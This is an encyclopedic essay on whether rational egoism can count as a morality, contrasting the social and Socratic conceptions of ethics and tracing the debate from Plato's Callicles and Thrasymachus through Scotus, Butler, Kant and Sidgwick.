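# Whether rational egoism can be a morality: the Socratic and social conceptions of ethics

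## The question and the terms it uses

Rational egoism is the view that each person ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. Philosophers have usually treated it as a rival to morality, or as the temptation that morality exists to restrain. Richard Moran (2025) observes in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that many moral traditions see self-regard as the root problem with human life and the main obstacle to goodness, rather than as one failing among others, such as cowardice or coldness. Yet Paul Bloomfield (2008) wrote in *Morality and Self-Interest*, a collection he edited, that on one old conception of morality even rabid, selfish egoism "still represents a form of morality, however mistaken it may be".

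Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "morality" means. Two people can agree on everything a selfish man does and wants, agree that he lives badly, and still disagree over whether he has a bad morality or no morality. The disagreement matters because a definition of morality determines which considerations a moral theory has to take into account and which opponents it has to answer. Bloomfield complains that philosophers tend to adopt a definition without noticing, beg the question against those who use a different one, and talk past each other.

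### Two conceptions of morality

Bloomfield contrasts a social conception of morality with a Socratic one, building on a distinction that W. D. Falk and William Frankena drew in the 1960s. On the social conception, morality begins with the question of how one ought to behave toward others. Every moral decision must take other people's interests into account, and morality does not apply where nobody else's interests are at stake, so a castaway alone on a desert island has only practical problems. Morality in this sense has roughly the same scope as justice, if justice is understood loosely to include all fair dealing between people.

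Most theories of this kind also require impartiality. Agents may not give special weight to their own interests, or those of their families and communities, when deciding what they ought to do. Kantians include this requirement by insisting that everybody could adopt the principle behind an act, and utilitarians by counting each person's welfare equally. Some philosophers relax it. Samuel Scheffler, for instance, has discussed "agent-centered prerogatives", which let people favor themselves to a degree so that morality does not demand ruinous sacrifices. Everybody must still be able to use this permission on the same terms. Impartiality usually accompanies the social conception, but the starting question does not require it, since someone could hold that morality is all about other people and that we owe more to some of them than to others.

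In *Too Much Morality* (2007), Stephen Finlay analyzes morality as essentially and radically other-regarding, and concludes that what people morally ought to do almost always conflicts with what they ought to do out of self-interest.

The Socratic conception starts from a different question, "How ought I to live?", which Bloomfield traces to Plato's *Gorgias* and *Republic*. In a later article, *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality* (2013), he grants that the label "Socratic" is perhaps a bit tendentious and disclaims any thesis about what the historical Socrates believed. Answering the question requires deciding how to treat other people, but it also covers every significant part of a life, however private. On this view, the castaway does face moral questions, since there are better and worse ways to live on the island. Even a hermit may have to choose between life and suicide, which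 Bloomfield regards as a moral choice if anything is.

On both conceptions, morality has final authority over a person's conduct. Bloomfield calls whatever has that authority the person's "rule of life". The conceptions differ over what can count as a morality. On the Socratic conception, a morality need not be impartial. A person who asks how to live may decide that living well requires fairness, or even strict impartiality, or that it requires neither. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams reads the question as "how has one most reason to live?" and insists that its wording does not favor ethical reasons over others in advance. He allows that the answer could be egoistic.

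Bloomfield's examples of an alcoholic and a glutton whose habits harm nobody else show how the two conceptions differ. A philosopher with the Socratic conception can say that such a habit is morally wrong because it stops the person from living as well as he could. One with the social conception will reply that he is imprudent but has committed no moral offense. On this view, moral theories are checks on people's inflated sense of their own interests, so a theory that issues prescriptions to serve those interests is not a moral theory. Both philosophers may tell the alcoholic to stop drinking, but they disagree about whether that advice is moral or merely prudential.

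Suppose that a parent could save a child's life by buying an organ that someone obtained illicitly, perhaps from a prisoner on the other side of the world. The parent loves the child but is also revolted by the trade. Philosophers who hold the social conception will count the wrong done to the prisoner as a moral consideration and the parent's love as a nonmoral, self-interested one. They tend to find something incoherent in the idea that morality might permit people to put their own interests first. Those who hold the Socratic conception count both considerations as moral. They see no incoherence in asking whether it could ever be right to sacrifice someone else's good for one's own, though they may still conclude that buying the organ is wrong.

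The case is slightly odd because the parent wants the organ for the child and not for personal gain. But "self-interest" in this debate often includes attachment to one's own people. Christopher Morris, who supplied the organ example and contributed a chapter on justice to the same volume, calls self-interestedness only an extreme form of partiality, and thinks partiality is the source of the trouble with justice. Williams makes the related point that a town's needs can make an ethical demand on a resident who is thinking of his own comfort, yet count as mere self-interest when someone sets them against the needs of a larger group. An egoist in the strict sense is concerned only with his own interests.

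Bloomfield doubts that there is a sharp border between the two conceptions. Moderate defenders of the social conception let an agent's projects soften morality's demands, and moderate defenders of the Socratic conception treat morality and self-interest as separate principles that a good life has to combine, so the moderate positions can be hard to tell apart. The egoist is a useful test because theorists at the two extremes disagree about whether egoism can be a morality.

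### What egoists believe

"Egoism" refers both to a theory about how people do behave and to theories about how they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines psychological egoism, the descriptive theory, as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. This claim allows for kindness, provided that the kind person ultimately aims to benefit themselves, and for weakness of will, since people can aim at their own welfare and fail to act accordingly.

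The standard difficulty for psychological egoism is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A defender can say that the soldier served himself by doing what he most wanted, but then every intentional act is self-interested. The claim becomes trivially true and no longer distinguishes this soldier from one who pushes somebody else onto the grenade.

Ethical egoism and rational egoism are both normative, that is, they concern what people ought to do. According to ethical egoism, I morally ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes my self-interest. Rational egoism has the same form without the word "morally": I ought to do the act if and only if, and because, it maximizes my self-interest. (Variants exist that ask only for a certain level of welfare, or that apply to rules or character traits instead of acts.)

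The "because" in these definitions matters as much as the "if and only if". Someone might believe that honesty always benefits the honest person in the end, but that one ought to be honest because lying wrongs the person deceived. They might recommend exactly the same acts as an egoist, but they would not be an egoist, because in their view benefit to the agent is not what makes those acts right. Jyl Gentzler (2012) makes the same point in a discussion of Plato, defining a theory as egoist if it implies that all facts about what a person has reason to do rest ultimately on facts about that person's self-interest.

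Neither normative theory depends on the psychological one. A rational egoist can accept that soldiers sometimes die for their comrades and hold that they ought not to. Nor does either normative theory imply that people should lie and steal at every opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that an egoist needs other people's cooperation, will lose it by breaking promises whenever that is convenient, and therefore does best by acting as if others counted. This argument does not apply where others have no power to help or retaliate. If a stranger is drowning and neither the stranger nor any onlooker will ever be able to repay a rescue or punish a refusal, the need for cooperation gives the egoist no reason to make even a slight effort to help.

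### The plain "ought"

The "ought" in rational egoism is the plain "ought", which concerns what there is most reason to do and is distinct from the moral and prudential "ought". James L. D. Brown (2023) illustrates the difference in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* with a family dinner at which a relative makes a derogatory remark. Morally, suppose, I ought to object. Prudentially, I ought to keep quiet, because objecting will spoil the evening and embarrass me. Knowing both facts, I can still ask what I ought to do, and I do not seem to be asking to hear either fact again. Philosophers also call this plain "ought" the all-things-considered "ought" or "ought simpliciter", and Robert Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, calls it "flavorless". For Allan Gibbard, asking what I ought to do in this sense seems just to be asking what to do. He adds that the rules of language do not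 settle whether I ought, in this sense, always to do as morality requires.

Some philosophers deny that any such "ought" exists. On their view, morality and prudence each have requirements, but there is no further fact about which to follow. David Copp's argument, as Brown reports it, is a regress. If some standpoint settles conflicts between morality and prudence, it must have more authority than either, and that claim must itself be made from some standpoint. If the claim is made from the same standpoint, it is self-endorsement, which is equally possible from other standpoints. If it is made from a different standpoint, that one must have the greater authority, and the same problem arises for it.

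Brown replies that the conflict was never real, because judging that prudence favors silence does not commit me to keeping silent. Only a judgment about the plain "ought" commits me to act. If the skeptics are right, the question that rational egoism tries to answer has no answer, which is a problem for egoism whether or not it is a morality. The Socratic question, as Williams reads it, would have no answer either.

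### Self-interest, and two ways of starting from it

Theories differ on what self-interest is. On desire accounts, it is the satisfaction of a person's desires, usually only self-regarding ones, such as a desire for one's own pleasure but not for a stranger's recovery. On objective accounts, it is having things that are valuable whether or not one wants them, such as knowledge or virtue. Hybrid accounts combine the two, so that knowledge, for example, benefits a person more if they also want or enjoy it. Hedonists identify self-interest with pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies their view as a desire or objective account depending on whether a person's desires determine what counts as pleasure. Twentieth-century critics of egoism mostly attacked hedonists, but Shaver notes that one critic, A. C. Ewing, also considered a "higher level" egoist who includes virtue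 in self-interest, and attributed this view to Plato and Aristotle.

What egoism requires depends heavily on how we define welfare. If my welfare consists in possessing the ordinary virtues, then egoism requires me to be just and generous, and it differs from common morality only in the reasons it gives. But suppose that all my preferences favor ignoring other people's troubles, and that none of them rests on a false belief. It then seems implausible, and rather paternalistic, to insist that my welfare lies in helping. I may have a duty to help without being any better off for doing it.

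This is why Bloomfield separates formal from substantive egoism. The Socratic conception is formally egoistic because a person who asks how to live begins by aiming at a good life for themselves, but this aim leaves open what a good life contains. One person may conclude that living well requires treating others well, while another may conclude that it means getting money and security and using people to get them. Both are formal egoists, but only the second, who values others merely as means, is a substantive egoist. Julia Annas, in her chapter of the volume, applies a parallel distinction to flourishing. A substantive conception identifies flourishing with some state, such as wealth, that can be defined without mentioning the virtues. A formal conception specifies only that flourishing is the overall end of a person's life and leaves its content to further argument.

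Bloomfield's remark about egoism is provocative because it applies to substantive egoists, who have considered how to live and chosen selfishness. It would provoke little disagreement if it applied only to formal egoists such as Aristotle and the Stoics, who start from the agent's own happiness, because few people would say that they had no ethics.

### Three questions about the egoist

To ask whether egoism "counts as a morality" is to run together three questions, which call for different evidence.

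One question is whether a particular egoist *has* a morality. To answer it, we would look at the role that certain values play in the egoist's life and decide whether that role is enough for them to count as a morality. A person may have a morality in this sense without having a theory. For example, a swindler who is a free-riding egoist holds that he should serve himself while everyone else keeps to ordinary honesty. He may live by that rule very consistently, though he would be dismayed if others adopted it.

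Another question is whether egoism, as a doctrine, is a candidate moral theory, to be considered alongside utilitarianism and Kant's ethics when we ask which moral theory is true. Answering it requires evidence about what any moral theory has to be like. Philosophers who think a moral theory must sometimes require sacrifices without compensation will say that egoism is not a candidate. Those who require only prescriptions that apply equally to everyone in relevantly similar situations will say that it is, since "do what maximizes your self-interest" is such a prescription.

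The remaining question is whether egoism is correct. Egoism could be a person's morality, and meet every condition for being a moral theory, and still be false. Ptolemy's astronomy was wrong to place the earth at the center of the universe, but it was still astronomy, and people navigated by it. Egoism might be mistaken because a child's drowning is a reason to save her whether or not the rescuer gains by it. That objection, if sound, would show that egoism is false, but not that it fails to be a morality or a moral theory.

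Bloomfield defines a person's morality as whatever set of norms has final authority for that person, and "ultimate morality" as the set that ought to have it, which is the person's own norms with every mistake removed. In the encyclopedia article *Moral Point of View*, Bloomfield (2019) also distinguishes having a false moral theory from having no moral theory. He points out that Stephen Darwall takes the ancient Greeks to have had no moral theory, rather than a false one.

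Egoism could also fail to qualify as a moral theory and still be true as an account of what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends that an ethical egoist who is challenged drop the word "moral", fall back on defending rational egoism, and let others decide what to call it.

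## Socrates' question and the egoists in Plato

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Callicles and Thrasymachus*, no Greek term, in Plato or elsewhere, corresponds neatly to "morality". The egoists in Plato's dialogues attack *dikaiosunê*, which translators usually render as "justice", while answering Socrates' question about how a person should live.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates puts that question to Callicles, an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions. Socrates says they are discussing "what course of life is best", a career of speeches and politics or a life of philosophy. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), his opponent is Thrasymachus, a sophist who teaches for pay. After a long speech praising injustice, Thrasymachus tries to leave. Socrates stops him by asking whether he thinks "the entire conduct of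 life" is a small matter, and Thrasymachus protests that he never said so.

In *Platonic ethics*, C. C. W. Taylor regards "How should one live?" as the fundamental question of Plato's ethics. He takes Socrates to be asking which life is objectively most worth living from the standpoint of the person who lives it. He argues that the question cannot mean "What is the morally best way to live?" because Plato treats Thrasymachus' reply as an answer, though a false one. Thrasymachus says that one should throw off the restraints of morality as far as one can and pursue one's own interests, which could not be an answer if the question were already restricted to moral ways of living. The Greek word for achieving the life most worth living is *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". Aristotle reports that everyone agreed that this was the supreme good but disagreed about what it consisted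 in.

### Callicles

Callicles joins the conversation because he thinks Polus, a student of the rhetorician Gorgias, conceded too much. Polus has claimed that doing wrong benefits a person more than suffering it, but has admitted that doing wrong is more shameful. Socrates argues that whatever is more shameful must be either more unpleasant or worse, and that doing wrong is not more unpleasant, so it must be worse for the wrongdoer. Taylor points out that this does not follow even if we grant Polus's admission, since an act could be shameful because it is bad for other people.

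Callicles withdraws the admission. He says that by nature whatever is worse for you is more shameful, so suffering wrong is more shameful than doing it. Doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, and the weak majority made the conventions to suit themselves. They call it unjust to take more than an equal share because, being inferior, they are glad to get an equal one. They train the strongest from childhood like young lions, but a man with enough force will one day trample on their rules and make himself master, which Callicles calls "natural justice".

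The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* finds a valid argument in this speech. Nature can show us what is just, and we should observe it where human conventions do not apply, among animals and between states. There the strong dominate the weak, so it is naturally just for the strong to rule and to have more. A modern reader will probably object that the first step derives a norm from a fact. But Plato, Aristotle, the Epicureans and the Stoics also appealed to nature in their ethics, so this objection would count against most of ancient moral philosophy. Socrates objects instead that Callicles has misread nature. He says that friendship, order and justice hold heaven and earth together, and that Callicles has missed this because he neglects geometry.

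Socrates also asks who the strong are. He argues that the many are stronger than any one man, so by Callicles' standard their rule of equal shares is just by nature. Callicles replies that by the strong he means men who are intelligent about public affairs and brave enough to carry out their plans, not men who are physically strong. Socrates then asks what such men should have more of, and suggests food, coats and shoes. Callicles answers that anyone "who would live rightly" should let his desires grow as large as possible and use his courage and intelligence to satisfy them. He says that most people cannot do this and praise temperance to hide their incapacity.

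Callicles rejects other people's rules, but he also says how one ought to live, names the virtues such a life needs, and condemns self-restraint in a man with power as shameful. Socrates thanks him for his frankness and says it will help to make evident "how one ought to live". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "immoralist" may be the wrong label for Callicles, since he sometimes seems to offer a morality of his own, and an old-fashioned one. It resembles the view of Homer's warriors, who thought the best fighter deserved the best cut of meat.

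It is unclear which of Callicles' values overrides the others. Socrates compares two men who have jars of wine, honey and milk. One has sound jars and can rest once he has filled them, while the other has leaky jars and must refill them day and night. Callicles prefers the life of the man with leaky jars, because he thinks a man whose jars are full has no more pleasure than a stone. He then agrees that pleasure and the good are the same. But fools and cowards enjoy themselves about as much as anyone, and cowards may well be more delighted than brave men when an enemy army withdraws. If pleasure is the good, fools and cowards are therefore as good as the brave and intelligent men Callicles admires. Callicles replies that of course some pleasures are better than others, as if he had never claimed otherwise.

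Callicles could have said that courage and intelligence are merely useful for getting pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would be out of character, because he admires the superior man without calculating what he gains from the admiration. If so, he has an ideal that can conflict with his desires, even though it includes no concern for other people's welfare. That makes his outlook look more like a morality. It also makes his morality inconsistent, though this is true of many people's moralities.

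Callicles is not quite a rational egoist. Under rational egoism, the weak should go on making laws against the strong, since those laws serve them. But Callicles holds that it is naturally just for the superior to have more, whether the person asking is weak or strong. He also cares about people other than himself. He despises a man who cannot protect those he cares for, and thinks a ruler would be wretched if he could give his friends no more than his enemies.

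### Thrasymachus

It is less clear that Thrasymachus has any norms of his own. He first claims that justice is the advantage of the stronger, explaining that in every state what counts as just is what benefits the established government. He later says that justice is "the other fellow's good". These claims conflict when the agent is himself the ruler. A tyrant who robs his subjects serves only the stronger party, himself, yet Thrasymachus calls him completely unjust.

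The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* lists several scholars, including Leo Strauss, who give priority to the first claim and read Thrasymachus as a defender of natural right, much like Callicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his claims as slogans about what just behavior usually does. On this reading, rulers write the laws for their own benefit, and people who have learned to respect the laws serve others at their own expense. Thrasymachus argues that the just man always comes off worse in a business partnership and pays more tax on the same property. If he holds office, he neglects his own affairs and offends his friends by refusing them favors. Thrasymachus adds that people punish and revile a burglar or a swindler but call a man happy if he enslaves a whole city.

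When Socrates asks whether justice is a vice, Thrasymachus will not say so. He calls justice "a most noble simplicity" and injustice good judgment, though when pressed he classes injustice with virtue and wisdom. Socrates remarks that this position is harder to answer than the view that injustice is profitable but disgraceful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Thrasymachus' hesitation as a sign that he has discredited the traditional language of justice and found nothing convincing to replace it. He comes closest in his admiration for the "real ruler", an expert who never errs in exploiting his subjects.

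Even on this reading, Thrasymachus ranks the unjust life above the just one and thinks people foolish to choose otherwise, which is a judgment about what they have most reason to do. If a rule of life needs only final authority over conduct to count as a morality, he probably has one. If it also needs its own account of right and wrong, Callicles offers such an account but Thrasymachus, on this reading, does not.

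Socrates replies to Thrasymachus that a doctor as such works for the patient's health, so a ruler who practices a real craft must work for the ruled. He adds that even a gang of thieves will fail if its members wrong one another, and infers that injustice within a single person will set him against himself. Finally, he argues that the soul's function is to deliberate, rule and live, and that it does this well only if it has its proper virtue, justice. He concludes that the just person lives well and is happy. Shorey comments that this last argument relies on two senses of "living well". Socrates is dissatisfied too, because he has argued about whether justice benefits the just person without first finding out what justice is.

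### Glaucon and the ring of Gyges

In the second book, Plato's brother Glaucon restates the case for injustice, which he says he does not believe, in the hope of hearing it refuted. He distinguishes three kinds of things we want: those we want for themselves, such as harmless pleasures; those we want only for their results, such as medical treatment; and those we want for both reasons, such as health. He says most people regard justice as they regard medical treatment. They would like to wrong others with impunity, but they fear being wronged even more. Since most of them cannot wrong others and also avoid being wronged, they agree not to wrong one another, and on this view justice is that agreement.

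Glaucon tells the story of an ancestor of Gyges to show that people practice justice unwillingly. The ancestor, a shepherd in Lydia, found a gold ring on a corpse and discovered that turning its setting inward made him invisible. He seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring.

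This story supports the psychological claim that nobody is just by choice. Even if this is true, it does not follow that anybody has good reason to be unjust, so the theory also needs the claim that people who believe injustice profits them more are correct. Glaucon tests that claim by separating justice from its rewards. He imagines a perfectly unjust man with a reputation for justice, who gets office, a good marriage and profitable contracts. He also imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who is whipped, racked, blinded and finally impaled. Socrates has to show that the just man is happier.

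Taylor compares the agreement to a mutual security club. Everybody gains from its existence, and the members will exclude anyone they catch not paying. But this gives nobody a self-interested reason to pay when they could avoid it unnoticed. Someone already committed to fairness has a good reason to pay, since not paying would be unfair, but the theory was supposed to explain why a self-interested person should make that commitment.

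Glaucon drops Callicles' division of people into strong and weak, so that everyone has reason to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting free rider perhaps the most durable form of the challenge. He differs in one respect from a free-riding swindler who thinks that other people ought to be honest, because on Glaucon's theory the advice to cheat applies to everyone. But each person has an interest in others not cheating. Glaucon says people would therefore praise a man who refused to use the ring of invisibility, while privately thinking him a great fool.

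### Health of the soul

Plato's reply takes up much of the rest of the *Republic*. He describes a good city with three classes (rulers, soldiers and producers), which is just because each class does its own work. The soul likewise has three parts: reason, a spirited part that loves competition and victory, and the bodily appetites. A person is just when each part does its own work and reason rules. Socrates concludes that virtue is "a kind of health and beauty and good condition of the soul", and that vice is its disease (*Republic*, Book IV, 443b–445a). If so, the owner of the ring harms himself whenever he uses it to steal, even if nobody finds out.

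A soul that is healthy in this sense might still belong to someone who treats other people badly. Taylor presses this objection against the *Gorgias* and the *Crito*, where Socrates already compares justice to bodily health. Callicles' life does need more order than he allows, since a person who satisfies every desire as it arises will find that the desires conflict. But Don Juan could supply that order by making seduction his main aim and refusing to let scholarship or quiet domesticity distract him. Taylor credits the *Republic* with a serious attempt to do better. David Sachs argued in 1963 that it still doesn't connect a healthy soul to just treatment of others, because Glaucon asked about justice in the ordinary sense, which forbids theft and fraud, and Plato's answer concerns inner harmony. Plato does say that a person with a harmonious soul would never embezzle or rob a temple. This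 is plausible if we think of thieves who cannot control their appetites, but less so if we think of Glaucon's unjust man, who plans like a skilled pilot and corrects his mistakes.

Plato could answer that Don Juan's reason serves his appetites when it ought to govern them, and that injustice in the soul consists in using reason merely as a means to other ends. That would exclude Don Juan, but to show that a healthy soul deals fairly with others, Plato would still have to show that reason has its own aims and that these include other people's good.

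### The Cyrenaics and Epicurus

Some later Greeks defended self-regarding ends in their own names. The Cyrenaics, who traced their school to Socrates' companion Aristippus, held that the end is one's own pleasure, above all the bodily pleasure of the moment. Aristippus thought intelligence good only for its consequences, a position Callicles would not take. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports that the Cyrenaics considered nothing just or shameful by nature and thought a good person avoids wrongdoing because of the penalties and the damage to his reputation.

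Epicurus also made the agent's own pleasure the end, but he thought the greatest pleasure was freedom from pain and anxiety. He argued that nobody can live pleasantly without living wisely, honorably and justly. Like Glaucon, he described justice as an agreement neither to harm nor to be harmed. He thought injustice was bad only because the wrongdoer can never be confident of escaping detection. A ring that guaranteed secrecy would remove that reason, so his answer to Glaucon works only if no such ring exists.

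Ancient critics attacked these views as mistaken accounts of the good. Cicero begins *On Ends*, his survey of the competing schools, with Epicurus and spends the whole second book arguing against him. Evidently, an ancient ethical theory could be taken seriously without starting from other people's interests. This is weaker evidence about ruthless egoists, since Epicurus recommended just conduct and valued friendship highly.

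### Did the Greeks have a concept of morality?

Bloomfield cites Falk and Annas for the view that the Greeks had a conception of morality and Darwall for the view that they did not. Falk attributes to the Greeks a descriptive conception, on which a person's rule of life is that person's morality. On that conception, Callicles has a morality if he really lives by what he tells Socrates, and the *Gorgias* is then a dispute between two moralities. But one could agree that the Greeks had a conception of morality and still deny that Callicles has a morality. Their ethics might have been moral because of the place it gave to justice and the other traditional virtues, and Callicles praises only some of these.

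Taylor defines morality as a socially regulated system of norms that restrains the pursuit of self-interest for the sake of cooperation. The nearest Greek terms, he says, are those for justice and the just. (*Dikaiosunê* is broader than "justice". *Plato's Republic*, an introductory textbook, explains that Plato uses it for moral goodness more generally.) The Greeks could therefore ask what was morally right, but this question came second, because they took it for granted that it is rational to seek the best life for oneself and thought the claim that it is rational to be moral needed defending. On this account, Callicles has an ethics and rejects morality. Yet Taylor also describes him as holding that conventional morality is "really or objectively immoral", which suggests that Callicles appeals to a moral standard of his own. By Taylor's definition, that standard cannot be a moral one,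 because its purpose is to free the strong from restraint.

Darwall set out his denial that the Greeks had a concept of morality in two essays of 2013, "Grotius at the Creation of Modern Moral Philosophy" and "Morality's Distinctiveness". The denial fits his account of the moral point of view, from which, in Bloomfield's summary, people have equal standing to make demands on one another and to hold one another responsible. Callicles rejects that equality, since he thinks the many should not hold their superiors to account. But if Darwall is right, Socrates had no moral theory to set against Callicles' view. Both would be giving nonmoral answers to the question of how to live, so Callicles' selfishness could not be what disqualifies him.

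## How self-interest was separated from morality and then dropped from ethics, 1300 to 1950

The nineteenth-century Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that Greek moralists recognized one authority that people have to obey, reason, and assumed that it was rational for people to pursue their own happiness. Modern moralists, he thought, recognize two, which he called universal reason and egoistic reason, or conscience and self-love. He credited Joseph Butler, an English clergyman whose sermons appeared in 1726, with stating this division clearly. T. H. Irwin (2008), in *Scotus and the Possibility of Moral Motivation*, argues that the theologian John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308, had already made the division. Once philosophers recognized two principles, they could reserve the name "morality" for one of them.

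### Scotus and the two affections of the will

Scotus was arguing against Thomas Aquinas, who followed Aristotle in holding that people pursue their own happiness as their ultimate end and that doing so is rational. Scotus replied that experience refutes the psychological claim. Someone offered a good thing can turn away without willing anything about it. People often act without considering their happiness, and a man may choose fornication even though he recognizes that it will not contribute to his happiness.

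His argument about justice came from Anselm of Canterbury, who had distinguished two "affections" of the will, one for advantage and one for justice. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, says that for Anselm these were largely equivalent to egoistic and moral motivation. Anselm argued that if God had given Satan only the will to be happy, and Satan believed that injustice would make him happy, he could not have avoided willing it and so could not be blamed. A creature with only a will to justice would deserve no credit for being just, since it could will nothing else. But people do deserve blame for acting unjustly, so they must be able to choose justice whatever they believe about their own happiness.

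Scotus accepted this argument and connected the affection for justice with the freedom of the will. An agent whose final end is happiness may often act justly, but only while he believes that justice benefits him. When he believes otherwise, his nature compels him to prefer his advantage. Scotus said that such an agent's desire would be natural, like an animal's, though it would belong to an intellectual nature.

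The argument assumes that happiness and advantage are the same thing. A follower of Aristotle would deny this, since acting justly is part of being happy, and would say that Satan was wrong about what his happiness consisted in. Scotus answered with the example of a brave citizen who dies for his community and expects no reward after death. This man wills his own nonexistence for the sake of a greater good. Scotus thought that even if dying bravely somehow made the man's life happy, a desire for happiness should not be among his motives.

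Irwin distinguishes between a pure motive and pure motivation. Someone has a pure motive if they want to do what is right because it is right, and pure motivation only if nothing else moves them as well. Scotus required pure motivation, and Irwin knows of no place where Scotus explains why. Without that requirement, the brave citizen is not a counterexample to Aristotle, who also thought that brave people choose brave acts for their own sake.

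Scholars disagree about parts of this history. Haratine, in *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness*, argues that Anselm had already separated the two, while others think that Anselm's will to justice only moderates the will to happiness. *How Scotus Separates Morality from Happiness* (1995) rejects the standard view of what the two affections do in Scotus's theory.

On Irwin's account, a being with only the affection for advantage would be incapable of justice or injustice, and so would have no morality, not even a bad one. But Scotus thought that human egoists have both affections and prefer the wrong one, as he believed Satan did. On this view, a selfish man is a sinner who has answered a moral question badly.

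The demand for pure motivation later led some writers to question whether people who seemed virtuous really were. Martin Luther held that pagans only appeared virtuous, because they acted from self-love. In the eighteenth century Bernard Mandeville extended the doubt to everyone. He said that someone who catches a baby about to fall into a fire is sparing himself the pain of watching it fall, and that someone who does good in secret enjoys contemplating his own worth. If any trace of self-love keeps an act from being virtuous, it is doubtful whether anyone has ever acted virtuously. Irwin replies that this argument treats motivation like the contents of a liter jug, in which any self-interest must displace some of the moral motive. People usually have both moral and self-interested reasons for doing what is right, and the moral reason may be sufficient by itself.

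Many English moralists drew a different lesson from Mandeville's work and gave up on disinterested motives. William Paley taught in an influential textbook that right acts promote the general happiness, and that we are obliged to do them because God will reward or punish us. He accepted egoism as an account of rational action, but his views about what people should do were fairly conventional. His teaching would not count as a morality if a morality could not rest on self-interest.

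### Butler and Kant

Butler says in the preface to his sermons that he will answer the question "What is the rule of life?" Bloomfield now uses "rule of life" for whatever has final authority over a person's conduct. Ralph Wedgwood, in his chapter of Bloomfield's volume, takes Butler's answer to be that we have overriding reasons to live virtuously. But Butler also called one's own happiness "a manifest obligation". He conceded that when we sit down "in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will serve our happiness, or at least not damage it.

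As Irwin reads him, Butler believed in two independent principles, self-love and conscience, with conscience supreme. On this view, an egoist obeys a genuine authority but wrongly denies that there is a higher one.

Immanuel Kant allowed prudence much less. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply only to people who have adopted a certain end, from categorical ones, which apply whatever a person wants, and he held that moral requirements are categorical. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, illustrates the hypothetical kind with a physician who tells a patient to rise early and take hard exercise. If the patient prefers good living to health, the advice no longer applies to him. One might think that all prudential advice is like this, applying only to people who want to be happy. According to Sidgwick, Kant thought a person could have a duty to seek his own happiness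 only so far as it was part of the happiness of mankind.

This contrast seems to exclude egoism from morality, because an egoist would have only advice to offer. Sidgwick did not accept the contrast. He observed that most people disapprove of a man who neglects his own happiness simply because he does not care about it. They regard him as irrational and think he *ought* to care. If they are right, the demands of prudence are categorical too.

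Sidgwick did accept Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law, which he understood to mean that whatever is right for me is right for everyone in similar circumstances. But he realized that an egoist could accept it as well. Such an egoist would say that when another man has to choose between his own happiness and the general happiness, he too must prefer his own. As a spectator the egoist might like him to sacrifice himself, but he would not expect it, since he would not do it in the other man's place. Sidgwick did not think that anyone could effectively refute this reasoning. His egoist is not a free rider, because he claims no permission that he denies to others. (Whether he is consistent was a question that philosophers took up again in the 1950s.)

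### Sidgwick's three methods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* describes *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) as in many ways the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition. Sidgwick nevertheless devoted one of its four books to egoism, because he defined a "method of ethics" as "any rational procedure" for determining what individuals ought to do, or ought to try to bring about by voluntary action.

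Sidgwick arrived at his list of methods by asking which ultimate ends people regard as reasonable. Many men sacrifice health and fortune to fame, but he knew of nobody who had deliberately maintained that fame was worth seeking for its own sake. He thought that only happiness and human excellence had a strong and widely supported claim to be ultimate ends. A person can seek happiness for himself or for everyone, which gives egoism and utilitarianism. The third method, intuitionism, holds that we can know without calculating consequences that certain rules, such as those of justice and truthfulness, are binding. Sidgwick put the pursuit of excellence under intuitionism because he took virtue to be the most important part of excellence.

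At one point Sidgwick comes close to a purely formal definition of a method of ethics. He says that a man who accepts any end as "ultimate and paramount" implicitly accepts as his method of ethics whatever reasoning shows him how to achieve it. By this standard, even a man who lives for fame has a method of ethics. Sidgwick limited his own study to ends that common sense regards as rational, partly because there would otherwise be too many methods to examine.

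Sidgwick defined an egoist as someone who estimates the pleasure and pain each available act will bring him and chooses the act with the greatest surplus of pleasure. When he introduced this method, he admitted that one may doubt whether it belongs among the "received" methods of ethics, because there are strong grounds for thinking that simple egoism cannot support "a system of morality, satisfactory to the moral consciousness of mankind in general".

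He included it anyway because so many moralists had accepted that it is reasonable for a man to do what will make him happiest. Butler had said so in the passage about the cool hour. Samuel Clarke thought that virtue deserved to be chosen for its own sake, but he had granted that it was not truly reasonable to die for virtue if one lost all possibility of benefiting from it. Sidgwick even thought that, according to common sense, the burden of proof was on those who recommend disinterested conduct.

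Sidgwick admitted egoism to ethics because people think it rational, but he doubted that it belonged there because it would not yield an acceptable morality. His wording reflects this. Egoism is one of his three methods of ethics and answers the question his book is about, but he does not call it a morality. In an account of how he came to write the book, he describes a conflict between the individual's interest and "either morality", meaning the intuitional and the utilitarian.

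### The distinction between persons

Sidgwick was a utilitarian. He thought it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally. He also thought it self-evident that one should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, a principle of prudence he considered implied in egoism.

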